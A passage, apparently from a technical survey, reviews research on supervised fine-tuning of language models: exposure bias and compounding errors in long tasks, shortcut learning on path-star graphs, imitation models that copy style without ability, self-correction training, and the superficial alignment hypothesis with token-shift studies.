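| Beam search, which tracks the 5 likeliest texts | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |

The term "near-quadratic" fits the shape of the growth curve but can mislead readers about its size. An excess of 39 per cent means that the error is 1.39 times that of a model with no accumulation, while the quadratic upper bound at 512 tokens is 512 times that model's error.

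Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not measure error accumulation. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on existing text, so it depends only on how well the model predicts the next token after prefixes from that text. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the model's error on reference prefixes, but at only 0.40 with its error per token on prefixes it had generated itself.

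The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues looked at short texts. If GPT-2's accumulated excess error under plain sampling rose linearly from zero to 39 per cent at 512 tokens, its error at token 60 alone would be about 9 per cent above the baseline. That is more than the 1 to 3 per cent He and colleagues found, but small enough for a comparison of BLEU scores to miss. Their small transformer also imitated the large one poorly even on good prefixes, which makes any extra error look small relative to the error already there.

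Arora and colleagues' metric may also overstate the problem. They used GPT-2 without fine-tuning it on Wikipedia, so its generated text can drift from encyclopaedia style towards the ordinary web text it was trained on. Its predictions would then differ more and more from the reference model's, even if GPT-2 made no mistakes. A reference model's predictions may also be unreliable after prefixes unlike its own training text.

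Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, applied the same metric to more recent models that answer questions about images. They trained small students, with 0.5 to 2 billion weights, to match teachers of 7 to 8 billion. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of over 100 tokens, they added up the divergence between teacher and student twice:

$$E_{\text{train}}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\text{demo}}}[D(s_t)], \qquad E_{\text{test}}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_\theta}[D(s_t)].$$

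The difference between the two widened with length. This alone does not show that errors compound, because a constant extra error per token would also produce a widening total. The excess percentage, whose baseline uses prefixes from the teacher, is more informative. For students trained by SFT or by ordinary distillation on fixed text, it rose quickly and then levelled off at about 30 per cent. At a steady 30 per cent, the extra error grows in proportion to length, as it does in the recovery model whenever the chance of recovery is above zero.

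The paper's own method also trains the student to match the teacher's predictions after tokens that the student has just sampled. With this method, the excess stayed between −10 and 10 per cent. The responses were no shorter, so length cannot account for the 30 per cent. But the method directly reduces the divergence that the metric measures, so the improvement shows more clearly that training can remove the mismatch than how much the mismatch harmed users.

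### Translation outside the training domain

Self-recovery depends on the model still having information to guide it after a mistake. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied a case where the model often lacks this information. They trained transformers to translate German medical texts into English, then tested them on software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." It translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as a warning not to drive or use machines.

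Annotators found that 1 to 2 per cent of the translations of medical text were fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 33 to 35 per cent on the other domains. To see why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar domains, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two had about the same probability. A model that starts a sentence from a medicine leaflet is therefore likely to continue it, because later tokens depend mostly on the English already written and hardly at all on the German source.

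They then continued training with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model samples several translations and learns to favour those closer to the reference. This reduced the share of unrelated translations to 26–29 per cent but brought no consistent gain on medical text, so exposure bias may do little harm on familiar inputs and considerable harm on unfamiliar ones. However, about four fifths of the unrelated translations remained, and the method changes the training objective as well as the prefixes, so the improvement may not come from reducing exposure bias alone. Searching more widely for the most probable translation increased the share of unrelated translations. With ordinary training, it rose from 27–28 per cent with one candidate to 37–39 per cent with 50, so the model often rated an unrelated translation as more probable than the alternatives.

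### Errors in a chat model's history

Recent work uses tasks with a right answer at every step to test models that have been through pre-training, SFT and often RL. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed, so that they could test execution separately from planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum.

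All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A small constant error rate would produce some of this decline. If errors are independent and permanent, as in LeCun's argument, a model with accuracy $p$ per step has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can complete.

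Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so a mistake carried forward was not counted again. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

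With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which the researchers attribute to the history's length. Accuracy fell further when they added errors without changing the length, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with over 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, and the researchers report that scale made self-conditioning worse.

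The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained by RL to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to check their previous answer gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. They also give a simpler explanation, that earlier answers had little chance to influence the next one because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from an ordinary model's context also helped, which fits this second explanation.

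The running sum is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These are rough figures from a manual search for agents that kept repeating mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a failing action because it never knew a better one.

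### Separate parts of a long task

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, built a 400-step bookkeeping task that scores three components separately, which helps show what went wrong when the success rate falls. For each record, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to copy a code and add two numbers, increase a counter by one, and recognize any code that had appeared earlier. The model's answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the task 20 times.

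The model got worse at recognising repeated codes. Its chance of making a first error at a given step rose from 0.19 per cent in the first 200 steps to 1.1 per cent in the rest. Part of this increase comes from the test's design, since a code can reappear after 300 steps only late in the run. At the short distances that occurred in both halves, the model did not miss more repeats, but it reported far more new codes as repeats (39 in the second half against 1 in the first), perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with. Copying and addition stayed roughly stable, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

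Serval also measured the rate of recognition errors using only steps at which the model had not yet made an error of any kind. The rate still rose, from 0.11 to 1.3 per cent, which self-conditioning cannot explain because the history contained no errors. The 1.3 per cent figure is based on just five errors, although a replication on another machine gave nearly the same result.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one counter value in the model's history at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it by the final check, 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message stated the correct value, the model returned to it within two steps. As in Kääriäinen's example of alternating digits, the model applies the rule correctly to a wrong starting point. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, those later steps would all be correct because each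 adds one to the previous answer, even though they all differ from the true count. Whether a study finds that errors accumulate therefore depends partly on whether it counts new mistakes or wrong values.

Even with an error-free history, the counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. Ordinary additions to the context can therefore start an error that the model carries forward. The task was synthetic, the model was small, and Serval did not test thinking.

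### Unfamiliar text, a poor writer or length

Length alone does some harm, as Sinha and colleagues show with error-free histories. Serval's late rise in errors is less clear evidence, because the number of codes to remember grew along with the length. But length cannot explain self-conditioning, which appears at a fixed length. The remaining explanations are that the text is unfamiliar to the model or that the model is imitating a poor writer. If unfamiliar text is the cause, a larger model that has learned from more data should make fewer errors, whereas if imitation is the cause, a better predictor should imitate more faithfully and make more.

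Sinha and colleagues' results on scale favour the explanation that the model is imitating an error-prone writer. They compare self-conditioning to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Here the examples are the model's own wrong answers. If so, the errors aren't specific to SFT or teacher forcing, because even a perfect model of human text would predict more mistakes from a writer who had already made many. The evidence is indirect, though, because a long list of wrong sums is both unusual text and the work of a poor writer, and the experiment never varies one without the other.

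A mistake can still influence a model that has recognized it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, and kept only the cases where the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. The new attempts still tended to resemble the draft in structure. Models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than with no draft, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. A failure to notice the error can't easily explain these results. They also suggest that the immunity of Qwen3's thinking mode on running sums may not extend to every reasoning model or task.

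The effect also extends beyond problems a model finds hard. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured accuracy on each problem over 50 attempts, with and without mistakes in earlier turns. For Gemma2 9B, a small open model from Google, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.30 after two wrong turns and practically zero after ten, so its accuracy without the mistakes no longer indicated its accuracy with them. Among commercial models given two wrong turns on spatial reasoning problems, the correlation ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.52. These correlations don't measure how much accuracy fell overall.

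Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers inserted, which a model may recover from more easily than its own. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers corrupted one step of a model's written reasoning on problems it had solved correctly, then made it continue from there. The model ignored the error and still reached the right answer in 45 per cent of cases, explicitly corrected it in 27 per cent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 per cent. A simpler, rule-based classification put the last figure at 43 per cent. Recovery was common under both classifications, but the model had already solved these problems and had not generated the wrong step itself.

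In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) used supervised training to teach models to spot and correct artificial errors inserted into worked solutions. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, although the artificial errors covered most of the mistakes the models actually made. Even when a model noticed its own error, it often repeated it.

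## How a model can fit demonstrations without learning the behaviour

A model with exposure bias has learned to continue the demonstrations correctly but goes wrong on prefixes they did not contain. A model can also learn the wrong rule. Its loss on the demonstrations falls because it has learned a shortcut or a style that predicts most of their tokens, but it fails on new prompts of the same kind, sometimes at the first token that matters. People who say SFT teaches only surface patterns usually mean this sort of failure. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

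### When the prefix gives the answer away

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task that shows how teacher forcing can produce such a shortcut. In a path-star graph, several arms lead outwards from a start node, and each arm is a chain of nodes. The model has to write out the path from the start node to a goal node at the end of one arm. The smallest graphs they tested have two arms of four nodes, as in this example, where the start is 12 and the goal is 19:

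- 12 → 30 → 7 → 41 → 19
- 12 → 5 → 26 → 18 → 33

The prompt lists the arms' eight links in random order (7→41, 12→5, 26→18, 41→19, 12→30, 18→33, 5→26, 30→7), followed by the start and the goal. Every graph has new random labels, so remembering that 30 led to 19 in an earlier graph doesn't help. The demonstration is 12, 30, 7, 41, 19.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from 19. The only link into 19 comes from 41, the only link into 41 comes from 7, and the only link into 7 comes from 30, so the path must begin with 30. But with teacher forcing, the model needs this search only for the first token.

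| Token to predict | Last token of the prefix | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | end of the prompt | Copy the start node |
| 30 | 12 | Trace the path back from 19 through 41 and 7 |
| 7 | 30 | Find the link that begins at 30 |
| 41 | 7 | Find the link that begins at 7 |
| 19 | 41 | Find the link that begins at 41 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the last three rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Here the cue is the previous node of the correct answer.

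A model that has learned only the lookup and guesses evenly between the arms has a loss of 0.69 on the hard token and almost zero on the other four, or about 0.14 per token. Given demonstration prefixes, it gets 90 per cent of tokens right on average, but in free generation half of its answers are wrong. If it starts with 5, it continues with 26, 18 and 33, following the wrong arm to its end without another mistake.

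The experiments came out almost exactly this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. One was GPT-2 Large, which was already pre-trained, so its training was a form of fine-tuning. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 49 per cent of the time with two arms, 19 to 20 per cent with five and 8 to 10 per cent with ten, which is no better than guessing. The models must have memorized the first node of each training path, since they couldn't find it on new graphs.

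Two further tests rule out accumulating errors as the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first node, GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end more than 99 per cent of the time on graphs with up to ten arms. When they supplied the correct first node to a smaller model, its accuracy barely fell even on paths of 40 nodes. The compounding argument also assumes that a model rarely makes errors on prefixes taken from demonstrations. Here the model gets the first node wrong 50 per cent of the time or more, even though the prefix before it is the same in training and in use.

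More data doesn't help because the lookup is correct on every graph. Once the model has learned it, the later tokens add almost nothing to the loss. Only the loss on the first node can still train the model to search backward, and that loss falls only when the whole search is correct. If the search takes four operations and the model could use any of ten for each, there are 10,000 combinations. A combination with three of the four right may predict the first node no better than chance, so the loss gives little indication that the model is close. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-arm experiment with training sets of different sizes, and accuracy stayed at 50 per cent at every size.

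### The dispute over the cause

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, and the results of two changes to the training support their explanation. When they reversed the demonstrations to run from the goal to the start, every token became an easy lookup and the models solved the task almost perfectly. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer tokens in the prefix with a meaningless placeholder. GPT-2 Large then reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on several of the graphs but scored zero on the largest ones, and the smaller models nearly always failed.

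Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, argued that much of the difficulty has causes other than the shortcut. A model trained to predict only the first node also fails, even though it has no later tokens on which to use the shortcut. The shortcut therefore can't be harming the model by drawing training away from the hard token. At most, it wastes information in the later tokens that could have helped the model learn the search. The presentation of the graph also matters a great deal. When Frydenlund kept the links of each arm in order and put the question before the graph, an ordinary model trained with teacher forcing learned the task in every trial. Overfitting was another obstacle, because with so many possible graphs a model can learn chance associations between particular nodes and answers.

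In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund got ordinary models to learn the task with shuffled links. Several changes to the training examples worked on small graphs:

- hiding some of the answer tokens in the prefix, or replacing them with random nodes;
- sometimes naming a node part of the way along the arm as the goal;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
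- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs.

Varying the goal or the length leaves the shortcut available, so removing it is not necessary for learning the search. Frydenlund argues that all these changes give a model smaller versions of the same search, which it can build on to learn the full one. None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs.

Replacing answer tokens with random ones is a crude form of scheduled sampling. It helps here even though the model has no trouble continuing its own prefixes, so a gain from noisy prefixes is not evidence that exposure bias was the problem. This may also be partly why random words helped Bengio and colleagues' captioning model.

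Huang and colleagues built a tree task in which the path branches at every node, so a model can't use the shortcut of working out the next node from the previous one alone. Ordinary training then improved with more data, which suggests that the shortcut does hold models back on path-star graphs. But a model trained to predict several tokens ahead still did better in most settings, so the shortcut can't fully explain the difference between the two methods. Predicting several tokens ahead isn't a reliable fix either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained this way failed on graphs with five arms, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them.

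It is still unclear how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write resolutions that follow from earlier events without learning to plan those events, but they did not test this. Frydenlund expects the problem mainly in tasks where a model has to reassemble a graph from shuffled links. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 60 to 65 per cent on Countdown, an arithmetic game. In SFT, the most likely parallel is a demonstration that states a decision before explaining it, such as a maths solution that starts with a clever substitution. A model would get much more practice at carrying out the substitution than at finding it.

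### Writing the missing step into the demonstration

If demonstrations fall short because they leave out the search, one remedy is to include part of it. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept teacher forcing but inserted a few nodes from later in the path before the hard token. In the example above, the demonstration might become 12, [7, 41], 30, 7, 41, 19, with special markers in place of the brackets. The loss now scores two short searches instead of one long one. Finding 7 takes two steps back from the goal, and finding 30 takes one more step back from 7.

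Training on a mixture of original and altered demonstrations raised accuracy on short paths from chance to 100 per cent, even with 20 arms. The models did not have to write the extra nodes when answering, so the training had also improved their ordinary generation. On ten-node paths, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in ordinary generation but reached 91 per cent when the model wrote a few later nodes before its answer.

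*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) shows that the same principle holds for much larger models. The models had to give only the first node, with no written reasoning. A small transformer trained from scratch could learn the task on arms of up to three nodes, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on arms of up to five. Models trained directly on longer arms never did better than guessing, although some that had learned on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight nodes. When the demonstrations wrote out the backward search, models no longer had the very hard task of discovering it from the answer alone, and they solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

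Training on the model's own attempts does not remove this obstacle. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) applied RL to a version of the task so hard that the model never produced a correct path. Every attempt earned zero reward, so RL had nothing to reinforce. Several methods designed to make RL more informative did not help, but adding easier graphs to the training set did, without any change to the RL algorithm.

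### Style without ability

A demonstration can also depend on knowledge that the model lacks. In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights. The main training set contained about 50,000 conversations users shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public chat servers.

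About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger starting model improved the results, but adding more ChatGPT data did not. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, one imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong.

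These models had changed in free generation, and users would have noticed the improvement, because the original models often failed to follow instructions at all. But the fine-tuned models had mostly learned the form of ChatGPT's answers. If a demonstration gives a book's year of publication and the model doesn't know it, training can lower the loss on similar examples by teaching the model to write a plausible year, but it can't teach the years of books that the demonstrations never mention. The result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that such training mainly selects a style.

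The benchmark results may slightly overstate the failure. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that some scores fell because the conversational training data did not match the format of the tests. They also found that narrow imitation worked, as models trained on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of one factual benchmark improved considerably on that benchmark and approached ChatGPT's score. Some of that gain may also come from learning the answer format, since the benchmark counts only exact matches.

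Later work overturned the broader conclusion that imitation is a false promise, at least for reasoning. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey research on SFT with long written-out solutions, many of them generated by stronger models, in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They call this training a crucial foundation for current reasoning models, and report that models perform much worse or generalize poorly when the demonstrations leave out the reasoning. A long solution shows the student the steps that lead to an answer, as the written-out search did for path-star graphs, whereas a typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 showed mainly the result.

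Gudibande and colleagues' findings about facts are a separate matter, because a worked solution supplies only the facts it states. They also found that a better starting model helped more than extra imitation data, and the models now trained on long solutions are far stronger than LLaMA was. Some of the later success may therefore come from abilities those models already had. Yu and colleagues cite some evidence for this. Reasoning paraphrased by a language model can work better as training data than manually constructed reasoning, even when it contains errors, so the usefulness of such demonstrations evidently depends on more than correct content.

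### Corrections of someone else's mistakes

Demonstrations that teach a model to correct itself have to contain mistakes, and these may differ from the mistakes the model makes in use. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solves a problem, receives a message that its solution might contain an error, and tries again without being told whether its first answer was right.

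They built two sets of demonstrations from the model's own answers. For the first, using a method called STaR, they kept the conversations in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. For the second, called Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with separately generated correct answers to the same problems. They also made a version of each set that included pairs of correct answers, to teach the model not to change an answer that was already correct.

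| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After Pair-SFT, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but nearly all of this 13-point improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it corrected rose by less than one point. With correct pairs added, the model's second attempts didn't correct any wrong answers or spoil any right ones.

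Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. They measured how much the second attempt differed from the first and found that the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. As in the path-star task, the prefix makes most of the target easy to predict, because a correct second answer often repeats much of the first. Copying the first answer therefore lowers the loss, even though it defeats the purpose of the demonstrations.

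They also found that the mistakes in the demonstrations differed from those the model made after training. As SFT went on, the model got better at correcting the fixed set of first attempts from the original model, including attempts at problems held out of training, but worse at correcting its own new first attempts. This part of the failure is exposure bias, with a whole wrong solution as the prefix. It arose even though the same model had written the demonstrations. As in Thinking Machines' experiment, training changed the model, so the stored samples no longer matched it.

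Their alternative, SCoRe, uses RL on attempts that the model generates during training. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the model can't succeed just by answering better at the start. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. On MATH, SCoRe's second attempts scored about 4.4 points higher than its first attempts, a difference 15.6 points better than the original model's. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the difference improved by 9.1 points.

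Pair-SFT achieved 13.0 of the 15.6 points, so RL's lead over SFT was much smaller than 15.6 points. A second attempt gained 4.4 points with RL, compared with 1.8 with Pair-SFT. Using the model's own attempts was also not enough by itself. Kumar and colleagues report that simple RL, which rewards only the correctness of the final answer, can collapse in the same way as SFT, which is why SCoRe needs the extra stage and the bonus. Wu, Kapur and colleagues' experiments with artificial errors also support the mismatch explanation.

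### Which failures better demonstrations can fix

Better demonstrations can fix the path-star failure, but only if they include part of the search, present the path in a learnable order or add easier cases. Training on the model's own attempts can't replace them if none of those attempts succeeds. Better demonstrations also help when a model has copied their style without gaining the ability behind it, if they show the missing reasoning or state the missing facts. If a model doesn't know a fact, it can't learn it from its own text.

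Of the failures described here, only the mismatch in self-correction requires training on the model's own text, because a stored set of mistakes goes out of date as the model changes. The corrections can still come from someone else, as they do in DAgger. But fresh mistakes don't prevent the collapse into copying, so the training must also reward actual improvement.

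## The superficial alignment hypothesis

The models that imitated ChatGPT learned its style but little of its knowledge. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that something similar is true of alignment in general. Alignment here means the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, through SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. The paper's superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use when answering users.

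The hypothesis combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Knowledge.** The facts a model can state come from pre-training.
- **Capability.** So do its skills, such as arithmetic, translation and programming.
- **Behaviour.** Alignment training selects among ways of responding that the model could already produce.

The claim about behaviour is compatible with fine-tuning changing what a model does. After fine-tuning, a model that used to continue a question with more questions answers it. How much selecting a format matters depends on which formats the model learned in pre-training. Pre-training text contains both refusals and instructions for doing harm, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests has also only selected a format it already knew.

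### LIMA's thousand examples

If alignment mainly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough to teach it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs (about 750,000 tokens). Of these pairs, 750 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

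Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model, also called LIMA, with other models of early 2023 on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no clear difference in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained by RL on human preferences. LIMA did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses, but training on better and more varied examples did.

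These ratings are good evidence of how a model behaves but weak evidence of its capability, because crowd workers had also rated the ChatGPT imitators highly. One of LIMA's smaller experiments shows how much SFT can change free generation. The training set contained only single exchanges, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations, a new version failed on 1 of 46. They plausibly infer that the model had learned to converse in pre-training, but it did not do so reliably until SFT included longer conversations.

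Zhou and colleagues also found that LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training while the quality of its own responses improved. Loss on demonstrations can therefore miss a real improvement in free generation, and it can also fall when generation has not improved.

### The token-shift study

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the models' next-token predictions. They compared pre-trained models, usually called base models, with their aligned versions:

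1. Give the aligned model a question, and record the response it writes when it always takes its most likely token.
2. At each position in that response, give the base model the question and everything the aligned model had written so far.
3. Find the rank of the aligned model's next token in the base model's list of possible tokens, ordered by probability.
4. Call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

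Across 1,000 questions, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and 7.8 per cent were shifted. In a comparison of three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each, 5 to 7 per cent of positions were shifted. Two of the three aligned models were trained with SFT but not RL, so the result also applies to SFT alone.

Many shifted tokens were words that organize a response or set its tone, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However". Others, such as "cannot" and "sorry", belonged to refusals and apologies. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the style of an assistant and the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

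They then tried to get the same style without training, using a method called URIAL that places a system prompt and three fixed examples of good answers before the user's question. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat, which are aligned versions of the same models. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that URIAL still did worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of chat models, especially with more capable base models.

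### Why a few tokens can change the whole response

The token-shift study uses teacher forcing. The base model predicts each token of a response written by the aligned model, and its predictions are never added to the text. With 22.3 per cent of positions marginal or shifted, the base model would have chosen a different token about 45 times in a 200-token response. Each time, the method continues from the aligned model's token instead. According to Lin and colleagues, when base models generate text on their own, they tend to repeat the question, invent further questions or add background instead of answering.

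Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the aligned model writes a 200-token refusal. The base model ranks the aligned model's token among its top three at 190 positions, so 10 tokens, or 5 per cent, are shifted:

- One is "cannot" in the opening words "I cannot help with that". The base model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.03 and prefers words such as "would", which lead into instructions.
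- Two come later, at "However" and "Instead", where the aligned model turns to more honest ways of dealing with mistrust. At each, the base model has a 20 per cent chance of giving instructions after all.
- Seven are choices of wording that make no difference to whether the model complies.

In free generation, the base model refuses from start to finish with probability 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 2 per cent, while the aligned model might do so 99 per cent of the time. The two models almost never respond in the same way, even though they agree closely on 95 per cent of tokens. Most of this agreement is weak evidence that they behave alike, because both can easily predict a passage about privacy and trust once a response has begun "I cannot help with that". Path-star graphs produced the same pattern.

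Researchers have confirmed the effect by swapping tokens during free generation. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL to solve maths problems. The base model solved about 8 per cent of problems from the AIME 2024 maths competition, and the RL version about 25 per cent. The team let the base model write each solution, but took the next token from the RL version wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. Replacing 38 tokens per response, just under 4 per cent of the tokens, was enough to match the RL version's accuracy. In the reverse experiment, 29 tokens from the base model lowered the RL version's accuracy to 8 per cent, although most of those tokens looked reasonable.

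This supports the capability claim, since the base model could complete correct solutions with a little steering. It also shows that changing 4 per cent of tokens can change accuracy threefold. These figures may not apply to SFT, which changed the same base model's predictions at many more positions.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, did something similar with ordinary assistant training. Whenever a base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.3 or 0.4, a much smaller aligned model supplied the next word. About 10 per cent of tokens came from the small model, most of them openings, list numbers and linking words. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, Google's Gemma-2 27B scored 12.4 per cent alone, 70.3 per cent with this help and 74.4 per cent in its own aligned version. The small model scored 55.7 per cent by itself, so the large one evidently had abilities it had not been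 using.

### More examples and new facts

LIMA's evaluation used chat prompts, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, chose tasks with answers they could check. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, programming, instruction following, or questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ according to a power law:

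$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of 36 per cent after 100 examples, 48 per cent after 1,000 and 62 per cent after 7,500, so ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 1.35. SFT clearly kept improving accuracy on this task beyond 1,000 examples. In programming, however, $b$ was 23.43 for the same model, and ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by only 1.1, which is much closer to the plateau LIMA reported.

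The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew. The researchers acknowledge that SFT may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had, so the improvement does not prove that the capability was new.

Llama-3 8B solved 14.7 per cent of GSM8K problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5 per cent after training on 1,000 maths examples. Preference ratings did not reflect this difference in accuracy. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24 per cent.

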